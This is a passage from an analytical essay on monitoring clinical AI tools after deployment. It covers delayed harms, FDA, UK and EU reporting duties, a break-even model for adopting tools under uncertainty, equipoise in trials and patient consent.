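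In Bern, the researchers used MedLog for 114 days to follow BEACON, the intensive care warning model. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The researchers confirmed this in the records, where 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many early alarms as patients who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending these early alarms to physicians.

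A more dangerous fault, which doctors could not see at the bedside, was that BEACON's risk estimates dropped as laboratory results aged. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the average estimate fell from 18% to 1%, which a doctor could easily have taken as a sign of improvement. Earlier researchers had tested for this problem before release but found only a minor effect, because their test left out the periods when important measurements were missing.

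The records also contain a probable false alarm. BEACON was less accurate for women than for men, and in early February 2026 the gap briefly crossed a warning threshold. Noori and colleagues think this happened because each 18-day period included few patients. A hospital that responded to every such warning might change a tool because of random variation.

At Mount Sinai in New York, MedLog tracked a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of almost three million predictions, so the error would hardly have affected the model's average accuracy.

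All these discoveries concern outputs, which staff could compare with events within hours or weeks. MedLog has a field for outcomes, but Noori and colleagues say to fill it in when feasible, because the outcome may come late or be in another organization's records. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues treat monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal for similar reasons. If a patient has a stroke two years later and goes to a different hospital, the first hospital may never find out.

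### Checking AI that reads scans

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) sets out how a UK radiology or cancer department should monitor its AI. The department first lists its tools and their versions and puts a named person in charge. It then monitors whether staff use the AI as intended (people), whether the AI processes all the relevant scans promptly (process), and whether it detects findings accurately (product). If something goes wrong, staff report it, discuss the error at learning meetings and work with the supplier on a fix.

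To check accuracy, the college recommends comparing the AI's output with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible. Otherwise the department can use follow-up scans or the radiologist's report. The report is the easiest of these to get but the weakest check, because the radiologist may have seen the AI's output first. If the AI misses a tumour and the radiologist trusts it, the radiologist will also report the scan as clear, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

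The college also wants departments to track how often radiologists disagree with the AI. A sudden rise may mean that a software update or a new scanner has made the AI worse. A fall is harder to interpret, because either the AI has improved or the radiologists have stopped checking it.

Hospital staff can audit only some scans, usually long after the patient has gone home. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, a method that checks every scan as it arrives. It works alongside commercial software for detecting bleeding in the brain. Five other models, trained separately, analyze the same scan. If most of their results match the commercial software's, the radiologist can have more confidence in its result. If they don't, she gets a warning to look more carefully. The hospital doesn't need access to the commercial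 product's internal workings, which companies rarely allow.

Suppose the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and the ensemble flags 150 scans as doubtful, including 35 of those 50. The radiologist can then concentrate on a group in which 23% of the results are wrong. But 15 errors remain among the 850 other scans, and she may check those less carefully because the models agreed. (These numbers are invented.)

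The ensemble can also give an early warning without anyone labelling scans. If the share of doubtful results rose from 15% to 25% in a month, the hospital would have a reason to investigate. But the method can miss errors that all six models share, for instance if none was trained on scans of children. Stanford HAI points out that uncertainty is only one part of oversight, and that poor images or flawed data can also undermine a tool. The hospital also can't judge from a correct reading of a bleed whether the treatment that followed was right.

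### Why delayed harm rarely reaches the FDA

American hospitals and companies report injuries from medical devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. According to Price's law review article *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers and importers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but hospitals don't have to. Individual clinicians and patients may report problems but aren't required to.

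This system works well for a pump that stops during an operation, because the failure is obvious, everyone knows which device was involved, and the manufacturer can examine it. It works much less well for a wrongly low heart-risk score like the 58-year-old man's. For his heart attack to be reported to MAUDE, someone at the hospital would have to look up the four-year-old score, suspect that it was wrong, regard the software as a medical device and connect it to the heart attack. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports, and his calculator's manufacturer probably wouldn't know about the heart attack.

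The tool might not have malfunctioned either, because software that follows a guideline that is wrong for a frail patient is still working as designed. The English QRISK2 fault was a malfunction, and under rules like these it could have become reportable once the company found it. But a duty to report known faults would not have shortened the seven years it took to find this one.

Price also describes serious gaps in the reports that do arrive. Babic and colleagues studied reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that 98% came from five devices. Most described the error only as a malfunction. Across all kinds of device, almost a third of reports are late, and most of those are more than six months overdue.

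*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the database left out some of the most important risks, such as a model being used on patients unlike those in its training data. This kind of risk is a property of the model, so it is hard to record on a form about a single event.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, since software that sorts scans can't break inside a patient, but the low rate of reported adverse events could also reflect harm that nobody linked to the device. More devices were recalled than had a reported adverse event, so companies recalled at least some without such a report.

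Reports can still reveal useful patterns. Price cites a study in which most reported problems with AI devices were technical, but problems with how people used the device or fitted it into their work were four times as likely to harm patients. Checking only the software would miss these problems with use.

### Software that the FDA doesn't review

The reporting duties apply only to medical devices, and US law excludes some decision-support software from that category. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

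- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart recordings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

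An AI program that marks tumours on scans is therefore still a device, and so is software meant to tell patients which drug to take. A program that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a drug, giving its reasons and sources, may not count as a device. If so, the company does not need FDA clearance for it and does not have to send reports to MAUDE.

The fourth condition relies on the doctor to catch errors, which makes sense if she can and does check the software's reasoning. In the Kenyan clinics, however, harmful advice often reached the final record even though clinicians were free to reject it. Explanations also can't help her much with omissions, because the software gives no reasons for a test it never mentioned.

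When a company makes an important change to software that is a device, it normally submits the change to the FDA, which reviews whether the new version is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Price warns that over a series of these reviews a product can become very different from the original, much as small declines between model versions can add up.

A company can instead get a *predetermined change control plan* approved with the device. The plan describes future changes and how the company will make and test them. Price gives the example of software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions. With a suitable plan, the company could extend the software to new smartphone cameras without another submission, but it couldn't start selling the software to patients. Such plans let companies fix problems sooner, though a test of image quality would not show whether patients later did worse.

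### The FDA's questions about generative AI

LLMs fit these rules poorly because the same model can answer a question about side effects and then propose a treatment. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers for the approaches it discusses.

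Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper would rate the risk of each function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving information without directing any action, to directing a clinician's or patient's action, to acting under supervision, to acting on its own. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

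This seems better than judging a whole LLM by its most harmless or most dangerous use. A general explanation of statins would rank low on independence, a recommendation to stop them would rank higher, and automatically cancelling the prescription would rank highest. But delayed harm makes the second scale hard to apply. In the earlier statin example, going without the drug raised each patient's ten-year risk from 10.5% to 14%. A reviewer thinking of one patient might call that a minor error, but across 100,000 patients it would mean 3,500 extra heart attacks and strokes.

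*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) contains 26 questions about risk, evaluation before release, monitoring after release, AI agents, and master files for foundation models. Foundation models are the large general models on which companies build their products. With a master file, the developer of a foundation model could give the FDA information that several device companies then rely on. Such files could also matter for monitoring, because a change to one foundation model can affect many medical products at once.

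The FDA had already asked about monitoring in more detail in autumn 2025. Price reports that the agency requested advice on how to detect declining performance, how to combine human and automated checks, which data to use, and how clinical outcomes and user feedback should inform updates. These questions are close to the ones a hospital would need answered about delayed harm, but the request doesn't require any company to follow patients for a year.

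The debate is partly about what the FDA should put first. The FDA's announcement (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting innovative medical products to market faster, while also promising to protect patients. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring after release. Vendors often can't see patients' later records, which suggests that a duty on vendors alone would mostly produce more checks of accuracy.

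### Duties in the UK and the European Union

UK manufacturers of AI devices must by law monitor them after sale. Since October 2024, hospitals and other providers have also had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret scans made with ionizing radiation, such as X-rays. The inventory must record the company, the product, the current version, the year the department first installed the software, and the year it installed the current version. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to include their other AI devices as well.

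With an inventory like this, a hospital that learns of a faulty version can quickly check whether it used that version and from what year. The hospital still needs patients' records to find out who was affected.

The college also tells staff to report adverse incidents to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. An incident counts if it caused or almost caused an injury, or if it affected the diagnosis or treatment someone could receive. A missed cancer therefore counts before it has made the patient ill, so staff can report some delayed harm early, but only if they discover that the AI missed the cancer.

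Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing this monitoring into technical, clinical and organizational parts. The clinical part would include late diagnoses, adverse effects, results for different groups of patients, and how often physicians override the AI. These measures are closer to patients' health than uptime or average accuracy, but they are the paper's interpretation of how to comply and are not listed in the Act.

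These duties also don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws. Until then, manufacturers still have to monitor their devices and report serious incidents under the EU's medical device rules.

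### Whether broad monitoring is worth its cost

Monitoring takes money and staff that a hospital could use for care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a monitoring system at the Mayo Clinic that took six months to build for one model. A hospital with 12 tools could probably reuse much of that work, but a small hospital may not have anyone to build even one system. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, who helped develop its monitoring framework, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised its cost by 20%.

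Heavy requirements could also hurt patients by keeping useful tools from them. If every clinic had to follow its patients for a year before it could use a note-checking tool like the one in Kenya, the clinics with the fewest doctors might be the last to get it. Large companies and hospitals can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Hospitals can monitor selectively. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends adjusting the frequency and depth of monitoring to the tool and its use. MedLog allows hospitals to keep detailed records during a pilot or after a major update, then record only a sample or the riskier cases. Under such a policy, a hospital would check a program that adjusts insulin more thoroughly than one that drafts appointment letters.

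This is sensible, but someone has to decide in advance which tools are risky, and tools that look safe can cause delayed harm. A fault in QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator, affected more than a quarter of a million patients, though few people would have considered it especially dangerous, since it gives a number to a qualified doctor who is free to ignore it. Targeting should therefore depend on how many patients a tool reaches, how long a mistake could last, and how badly one wrong answer could injure someone.

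Selective monitoring also works better if the hospital records which version of each tool it used for each patient. Keeping this record costs much less than reviewing the patients' care. If someone suspects two years later that a version caused harm, the hospital can compare the outcomes of patients exposed to it with those of other patients. Without the record, the hospital may be unable to work out which patients were exposed, however much it spends.

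It is less clear who should pay for monitoring. Price points out that insurers rarely reimburse the infrastructure for continuous monitoring, and that hospitals get little benefit from sharing what they find. A hospital that discovers a fault bears the cost of the search, while every other hospital with the same tool benefits, so hospitals left to themselves will probably monitor less than patients as a whole need. Public funding or shared monitoring centres could correct this without requiring each small clinic to build its own system.

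Price also recommends that hospitals share their successes. If one hospital's patients do better with a tool than another's, the difference may come from how staff use it, and the second hospital could adopt the same practices. An injury database can't supply that information because hospitals don't file incident reports about patients who stayed well.

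## Weighing delayed harm against speed, access and breadth of information

Monitoring can get a harmful tool withdrawn sooner, but when the harm is delayed, this will often still take months or years. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the benefits to patients, such as quicker decisions, care where there is no doctor, or knowledge their own clinician lacks.

### When speed, access and breadth matter most

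Speed matters most when hours decide the outcome. In a severe ischaemic stroke, brain tissue keeps dying until blood flow returns, and doctors have limited time to remove the clot (a thrombectomy). The Digital Medicine Society's *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* credits AI-supported brain imaging with doubling the thrombectomy rate across 26 NHS hospitals and improving how well patients functioned when they left. Some of the increase in thrombectomies may have had other causes. But a tool like this can do a lot of good quickly, and some of its failures will show within days.

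High blood pressure does its damage over years. *Pinpointing danger in hypertension* (Harvard Gazette, 2015) describes a study of 88,756 patients in which delays of more than 1.4 months in stepping up treatment were associated with a higher risk of death or an acute cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack. Most patients who needed stronger treatment waited longer than that. The study was observational, and the patients who waited may have differed in other ways, such as missing appointments. If the result is roughly right, a patient who needs stronger treatment gains little by getting an answer from an LLM today instead of from a specialist next week, but she could gain a great deal from a tool that prevented a six-month delay in stepping up her treatment.

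Access matters most where the alternative is no care. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) examines IDx-DR, software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In a study at ten primary care sites, technicians with four hours' training took the pictures. The software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease, who made up about 24% of the total, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. Among 1,000 similar patients, it would refer 209 of the 240 with more than mild disease, miss 31, and refer 76 of the others. Eye specialists working under similar conditions have detected between 33% and 73% of cases, so they would miss 65 to 161 of the 240.

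A clinic with no eye specialist could gain from this, but the 31 patients the software misses are told to come back in a year, which is a silent error. The 209 benefit only if someone can treat them, so *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) recommends that trial sites document how many referrals they can handle before they enrol anyone. McCradden and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether IDx-DR gets patients to a specialist sooner or saves their sight.

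Breadth of information is most useful when a problem lies outside the clinician's own field. In one study, an OpenAI model read the triage notes of 76 emergency patients and gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that there were only two comparison physicians, that neither was an emergency doctor, and that naming a diagnosis isn't really what emergency doctors do at triage. The physicians' lack of emergency training matters less here, because many clinicians consult LLMs about specialties other than their own. A bigger limitation is that all 76 patients were admitted to hospital, so the study can't show how the model would do with patients who go home, whose wrong diagnoses could go unnoticed for months.

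An AI model's broad knowledge can also support opposite conclusions. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case from Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, about a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. When Kohane asked GPT-4 to answer as a children's hormone specialist, it recommended growth hormone. When asked to answer as a health insurer's representative, it gave scientifically grounded reasons for refusing to pay for the treatment. A specialist could weigh the two answers, but a doctor from another field might accept whichever one her prompt produced.

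### A break-even point for adoption

Suppose a hospital can't tell in advance whether a tool is sound or faulty. A simple model of its decision needs five quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the tool is faulty.
- *b* is the average gain per patient if the tool is sound, in years of healthy life.
- *h* is the average loss per patient if the tool is faulty, in the same unit.
- *T* is the number of months the hospital expects to use the tool.
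- *D* is the detection delay in months. The hospital stops using a faulty tool at that point, so *D* can't be longer than *T*.

If the same number of patients start with the tool each month, adoption pays on average when

(1 − *q*)*bT* > *qhD*

The left side is the chance that the tool is sound times the good it would do, and the right side is the chance that it is faulty times the harm it would do before anyone stopped it. The number of patients a month multiplies both sides, so it cancels out.

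With the invented values *q* = 0.1, *b* = 0.002, *h* = 0.02 and *T* = 60, a sound tool gives the average patient about 18 hours of healthy life, and a faulty one takes away about a week. If a serious event takes away a year of healthy life, a sound tool prevents one event per 500 patients and a faulty tool causes one per 50.

The left side is 0.9 × 0.002 × 60 = 0.108, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.02 × *D* = 0.002*D*. They are equal when *D* is 54 months. In the earlier example, a health system needed about 50 months to detect a harm of this size, so the expected benefit of adoption would narrowly exceed the expected harm. If nobody finds the fault, the tool does harm for all 60 months, the right side reaches 0.12, and the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

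The table shows the longest detection delay, in months, at which the benefits of adoption still outweigh the harm. "Any" means they do so even if the hospital never finds the fault.

| Chance that the tool is faulty | *h* = 0.01 | *h* = 0.02 | *h* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any | Any | 57 |
| 10% | Any | 54 | 27 |
| 20% | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 30% | 28 | 14 | 7 |

The hospital can allow half as much time if the harm is twice as great, and less than half if a fault is twice as likely, because a higher chance of a fault also makes the tool less likely to do any good.

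In practice *h* and *D* are linked, because larger harms are detected sooner. The same health system would need about 22 months to detect a harm of 0.04 and 159 months to detect one of 0.01. With *q* at 0.1, the expected loss on the right side is 0.088 for the large harm, 0.100 for the middle one and 0.060 for the small one, which would go undetected for the full five years. The middle harm has the highest expected loss because it is serious enough to matter and still takes years to detect.

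A tool may also have no effect. McCradden and colleagues cite a review in which 40% of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. If 40% of tools had no effect and another 10% were faulty, the left side would fall to 0.5 × 0.002 × 60 = 0.06, and the break-even delay would fall to 30 months. The true share of tools with no effect is probably lower, because a small trial can miss a real benefit.

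### Testing first, and other things the formula omits

The formula compares adopting a tool with never adopting it, but a hospital can also test it. The next table uses the same values for a health system with 200 new patients a month.

| Policy | Expected healthy years gained over five years |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 |
| Give everyone the tool, and never find a fault | −2.4 |
| Give everyone the tool, and find any fault after 50 months | 1.6 |
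| Give it to a random half for 50 months, then to everyone or no one | 2.6 |
| Do the same jointly with nine other systems, for 16 months | 15.5 |
| Let other systems run the 16-month test, then follow the result | 15.8 |

The last three rows assume the test result is correct. The third row is optimistic, because a health system that gives everyone the tool has no comparison group of its own. Testing jointly does far better than adopting immediately or refusing, because the result comes while most of the five years remain. But each system does slightly better still by letting others test first, and if they all wait, nobody runs the test.

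Harm can also continue after a hospital withdraws a tool, such as when a wrong "low risk" entry stays in a patient's notes. If this remaining harm equalled that from another six months of use, the effective delay in the example would be 56 months, and the harms of adoption would outweigh its benefits.

A hospital can switch off a tool but can't undo a stroke the tool caused. Waiting can also leave patients with strokes that a good tool would have prevented, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify delay. A stronger reason for caution is that giving every patient the tool removes the comparison group.

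The average patient can also gain while one group is harmed. Suppose a tool gives nine patients in ten an extra 0.01 years of healthy life but takes 0.07 years from the tenth, who is frail. The average gain is still 0.002 years, so the tool counts as sound in the model even though each frail patient loses nearly a month. In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass, Goodman and colleagues (2013) reject that kind of averaging when the people who lose are already disadvantaged. Their framework, which is for health services that study their own care as they deliver it, sets a presumption against studies whose ill effects fall disproportionately on socially or economically disadvantaged patients. It also calls for scrutiny when the benefits go mainly to people who are already well off, such as those with internet access at home.

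### Requiring evidence on patient outcomes first

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of efforts to improve the quality of care, in which hospitals measured and improved processes that seemed linked to good outcomes. Some of those processes turned out to have little effect on patients. He thinks AI research is repeating the mistake by testing how well a model gathers information or follows guidelines, often with simulated patients. Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg take a similar view in *Nature Medicine*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they want more randomized trials and more attention to outcomes that matter to patients.

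*Equipoise in Research* (London, 2017) discusses a case that shows why a strong impression isn't enough. Some intensive care doctors were convinced that a video laryngoscope, which uses a camera to help them insert a breathing tube, was better than the older instrument. A randomized trial found no better clinical outcomes and possibly more life-threatening complications.

This position is difficult to put into practice. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the medical journal *JAMA* convened, with Wiens and London among the participants. The report calls relying on randomized trials by default quite impractical, at least as researchers now run them. The same tool may work differently in an emergency department and on a ward, so it might need several trials, and measuring outcomes can cost more than developing the tool.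 Investigators had to enrol more than 400,000 people to study whether a smartwatch could identify one heart-rhythm disorder.

Angus and colleagues see some hope in cheaper trials that run inside the medical record, much as insurers and other companies routinely test two versions of a digital tool on random groups of customers. Such trials would make it more realistic to demand evidence on outcomes. Some patients would still have to use the tool before that evidence is available, because the evidence has to come from them.

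### Adopting now where existing care is worse

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), by the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others, makes the boldest case for adoption. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, having a doctor correct it will tend to make the results worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030.

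*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) makes the argument in moral terms. It argues that patients can claim AI tools as part of their right to health, but only to the extent that the tools significantly improve their health, and it warns that poor care may be worse than none.

That condition is hard to meet with the evidence Emanuel and colleagues describe. Prescribing in line with guidelines is only a process measure, and a few weeks of good performance is weak evidence in chronic disease, where delayed harm is most likely. The evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill is also weak. Emanuel and colleagues also have commercial interests. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that Neal Khosla, a co-author, runs a health technology company. They may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want evidence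 from people without a stake in the answer.

The argument for adopting now is strong where patients would otherwise get no care, and much weaker for chronic disease in a well-staffed clinic. In a clinic that has lost its last doctor, if a sound tool gained 0.01 years per patient instead of 0.002 and the other values were unchanged, adoption would do more good than harm even if a fault went undetected for the full five years. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that doctors have to stay involved, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Probably few people would, but emergency rooms have doctors, so a clinic without one is a better test of whether to adopt AI.

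### Adopting only with monitoring that could detect failure

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in April 2026 that autonomous AI should need a licence, much as a doctor does. Bergman explained the idea to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic whose patients now wait weeks or drive for hours. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and then work under supervision while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it would get a licence lasting a year or two for a defined range of tasks, which might exclude prescribing. Monitoring would continue throughout. Bergman also wants every health system to measure outcomes in its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over.

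In the model, exams and supervised practice lower *q*, and monitoring shortens *D*. But the exams test knowledge, and supervisors mostly catch errors they can recognize in the notes. In the example, a tool that raised the event rate by two percentage points would have had its annual licence renewed four times before the harm was detected in month 50.

Most hospitals also probably couldn't do the monitoring. Angus and colleagues report that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he didn't believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. They add that most standards for responsible AI address safety problems, such as invented facts, or compliance with procedures, not whether patients do better. The National Academy of Medicine's *The opportunity cost of market narratives in health care AI* finds that few institutions can specify what level of performance would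 make them reassess a tool.

The effect of "adopt with monitoring" depends on what the hospital monitors. If it monitors only uptime and accuracy, *D* for a delayed harm may be no shorter than with no monitoring. If it keeps a comparison group and counts patient outcomes, the policy is close to what Ranji, Wiens and Goldenberg ask for, except that patients start to benefit sooner.

### Whether harm done by a tool counts for more

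The model values a year of healthy life equally whether a patient loses it because of a faulty tool or because she went without a good one. Many people would give the first loss more weight. If harm from the tool is multiplied by a weight *w*, adoption is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*)*bT* > *wqhD*. With a detection delay of 50 months, the break-even value of *w* is 1.08, so anyone who counts harm from the tool even 10% more heavily would reject it. At *w* = 2, the hospital would have to find faults within 27 months for adoption to be worthwhile.

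A hospital has reasons to set *w* above 1. It is more directly responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent, and patients trust it not to make them worse. The people harmed may also be different from those who benefit, and they never agreed to the exchange.

Faden and colleagues show how this way of thinking can go wrong. A programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that carry drugs into large veins, saved thousands of lives in intensive care. Concerns about research ethics oversight nearly halted its expansion. Meanwhile, roughly 30,000 Americans a year were dying unnecessarily from such infections, and few people raised ethical concerns about these deaths.

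The distinction between harm from using a tool and harm from lacking one is also less clear for AI than for a drug. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so patients harmed by a tool will often have missed a test or treatment, as would patients harmed by the lack of one. In both cases, someone's decision led to the missed care. It seems reasonable to give some extra weight to harm from a tool that a hospital imposes on patients without telling them, but it is hard to justify counting that harm double when the alternative is an overworked clinic that misses the same things.

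Professional liability may still push doctors towards caution. *Beyond Automation* (2026) argues that a doctor can be at fault for relying on an opaque system too early or for failing to use a good one. The second is a fault only once a tool is well validated, accessible and suited to the case. Until then, a doctor takes more legal risk by using the tool than by ignoring it, whatever the effect on her patients.

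### When chance may decide who gets the tool

Randomizing patients can seem wrong to a doctor who believes that one option is better. The usual answer is *equipoise*, which London defines as allowing researchers to randomize when there is uncertainty or expert disagreement about the options, as long as experts don't agree that something else would be better for that participant. London argues that if patients may properly see either of two competent doctors who disagree, it can't ordinarily be wrong to let chance choose between the treatments those doctors would recommend.

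An older version of the idea required an individual expert to be split 50–50. London (2023) calls that unworkable because the available information will rarely leave anyone exactly balanced. One criticism of his own version is that it is too permissive, because it allows randomization even when a patient's doctor has a firm view. London replies that requiring every doctor to be unsure would block useful research without a credible prospect of making patients better off.

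In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (2017), Hey, London and colleagues defend equipoise because it keeps each arm of a trial consistent with competent care. In the same debate, Annette Rid and Franklin Miller call it a mistake to make research ethics conform to the norms of clinical practice. On a view like theirs, informed consent and strict limits on risk might justify a trial even when most experts favour one option. This disagreement would matter if most doctors came to favour an AI tool before anyone had measured its effect on health.

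Experts disagree about AI. Emanuel expects AI alone to give the best care, while Wachter, his co-author on the licensing proposal, has argued that the best care will come from doctors using AI. A general dispute about the future doesn't by itself establish equipoise for a particular tool and group of patients. But the break-even example suggests that equipoise can arise easily. An expert who is 90% sure that a tool is sound can still have almost no reason to prefer it if the other 10% is the chance of a harm that takes four years to find.

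Equipoise is harder to defend where the alternative is no care and experts agree that the tool is better than nothing. Even there, a health service that can't equip every clinic at once could draw lots to decide which go first. The clinics still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and nobody would lose a place they would otherwise have had.

### What patients should know and what they can refuse

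Faden and colleagues don't think every study needs each patient's express consent. Patients have little at stake in some choices, such as how often a hospital repeats a simple blood test. For low-risk activities like reviews of anonymized records, they argue that patients have a duty to take part, because they benefit from what earlier patients contributed. A trial of an experimental device would still need full informed consent. According to slides on the framework hosted by the University of Michigan, a study needs more oversight and patient authorization the more it compromises patients' rights, their doctors' judgment or the quality of their care, or adds burdens such as extra visits.

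By that rule, a general notice to patients would probably be enough for a hospital to test software that checks notes for missing follow-up, provided that doctors remained free to ignore the software. The hospital would need a patient's agreement before randomly assigning either software or a doctor to adjust their heart drugs.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, applies a similar distinction to ordinary care. Patients would have a right to know when an AI is treating them. A supervised service would have to disclose its use of AI, and an autonomous service would also have to get the patient's acknowledgment.

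Disclosure alone doesn't tell patients much about delayed harm, because an honest notice would sometimes have to say that nobody has measured whether people are better off a year later. The right to refuse also does little for patients who can't see a doctor instead. If the nearest doctor is three hours away, a patient may sign the form because she has no real choice.

Refusals can also bias a hospital's results. If frail patients are more likely to refuse, comparing patients who used the tool with those who didn't will make it look safer than it is, because the group without it will include more high-risk patients. That is a reason to compare patients by the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who later decline, but it doesn't justify hiding the tool from them.

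### Drugs, doctors and the right standard of comparison

Some researchers think AI is held to too low a standard. *Innovative care models* (2025) points out that a new drug typically needs randomized trials before it is licensed, while hospitals often introduce AI into care without such trials. Others think AI faces a stricter standard because it is expected to explain its reasoning. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives more weight to accuracy than to explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked.

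Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, meaning that AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. McCradden and colleagues, including London, also want standards "symmetrical" with those for other interventions, with credible evidence that a tool serves patients better than the available alternatives. Consistency therefore requires evidence but not an explanation, and most AI tools don't yet have enough evidence.

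*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) argues that inaccuracy, bias and self-fulfilling prophecies aren't enough to rule out using AI to judge whether further treatment would be futile, because existing practice has risks too. That is true, but self-fulfilling predictions can distort the comparison between AI and existing practice.

An LLM is also hard to place among other interventions. Angus and colleagues observe that tools capable of so many tasks resemble health professionals more than devices. A table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* pairs "AI national board examinations" with a doctor's exams and an "AI residency" with supervised training. Nobody runs a randomized trial of a newly qualified doctor, so by this standard an AI wouldn't need one either. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), a panel agreed that AI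 differs from other interventions but disagreed about how much, and whether trial ethics should change as a result.

AI tools differ from doctors in scale, because every copy of a tool can make the same mistake. The number of patients doesn't change the break-even delay, but it does change how much testing is justified. Suppose a trial used resources that could otherwise provide 50 years of healthy life. In the example, one health system testing alone expects to gain 2.6 years, too little to justify the trial, while ten systems testing together expect to gain about 155. It is therefore consistent to judge AI tools and doctors alike by the good they do, and still ask for stronger evidence about a tool that will treat millions of people than about one new doctor.

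## Rules for starting, limiting and stopping the use of a tool

A health system can use a new tool while still collecting evidence about it. It can run the tool at first without showing clinicians the output, introduce it at a few clinics at a time, or treat some patients without it. It can also set dates for rechecking each patient's treatment and decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. These measures catch different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them.

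### Running the tool silently

In silent running, clinicians treat patients without seeing the tool's output, and someone later compares that output with the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

Running a tool silently works well for finding faults in the data. If TPP had run its built-in QRISK2 calculator silently for a month and compared the scores with those GPs got by entering the details by hand, it would probably have found the missing codes before they affected anyone's treatment.

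Silent running can also test a risk prediction over any period, because the tool hasn't influenced anyone's care. It is a much weaker test of a tool that recommends treatment. Suppose the tool and the clinicians agree on 850 of 1,000 patients. For the other 150, the hospital learns how patients did on the treatment the clinician chose, but not how they would have done on the one the tool recommended. Experts can review those 150 disagreements, but a longer silent run would only add more of them. Patients also don't benefit from the tool during a silent run, because clinicians don't see its advice.

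### Introducing the tool in stages

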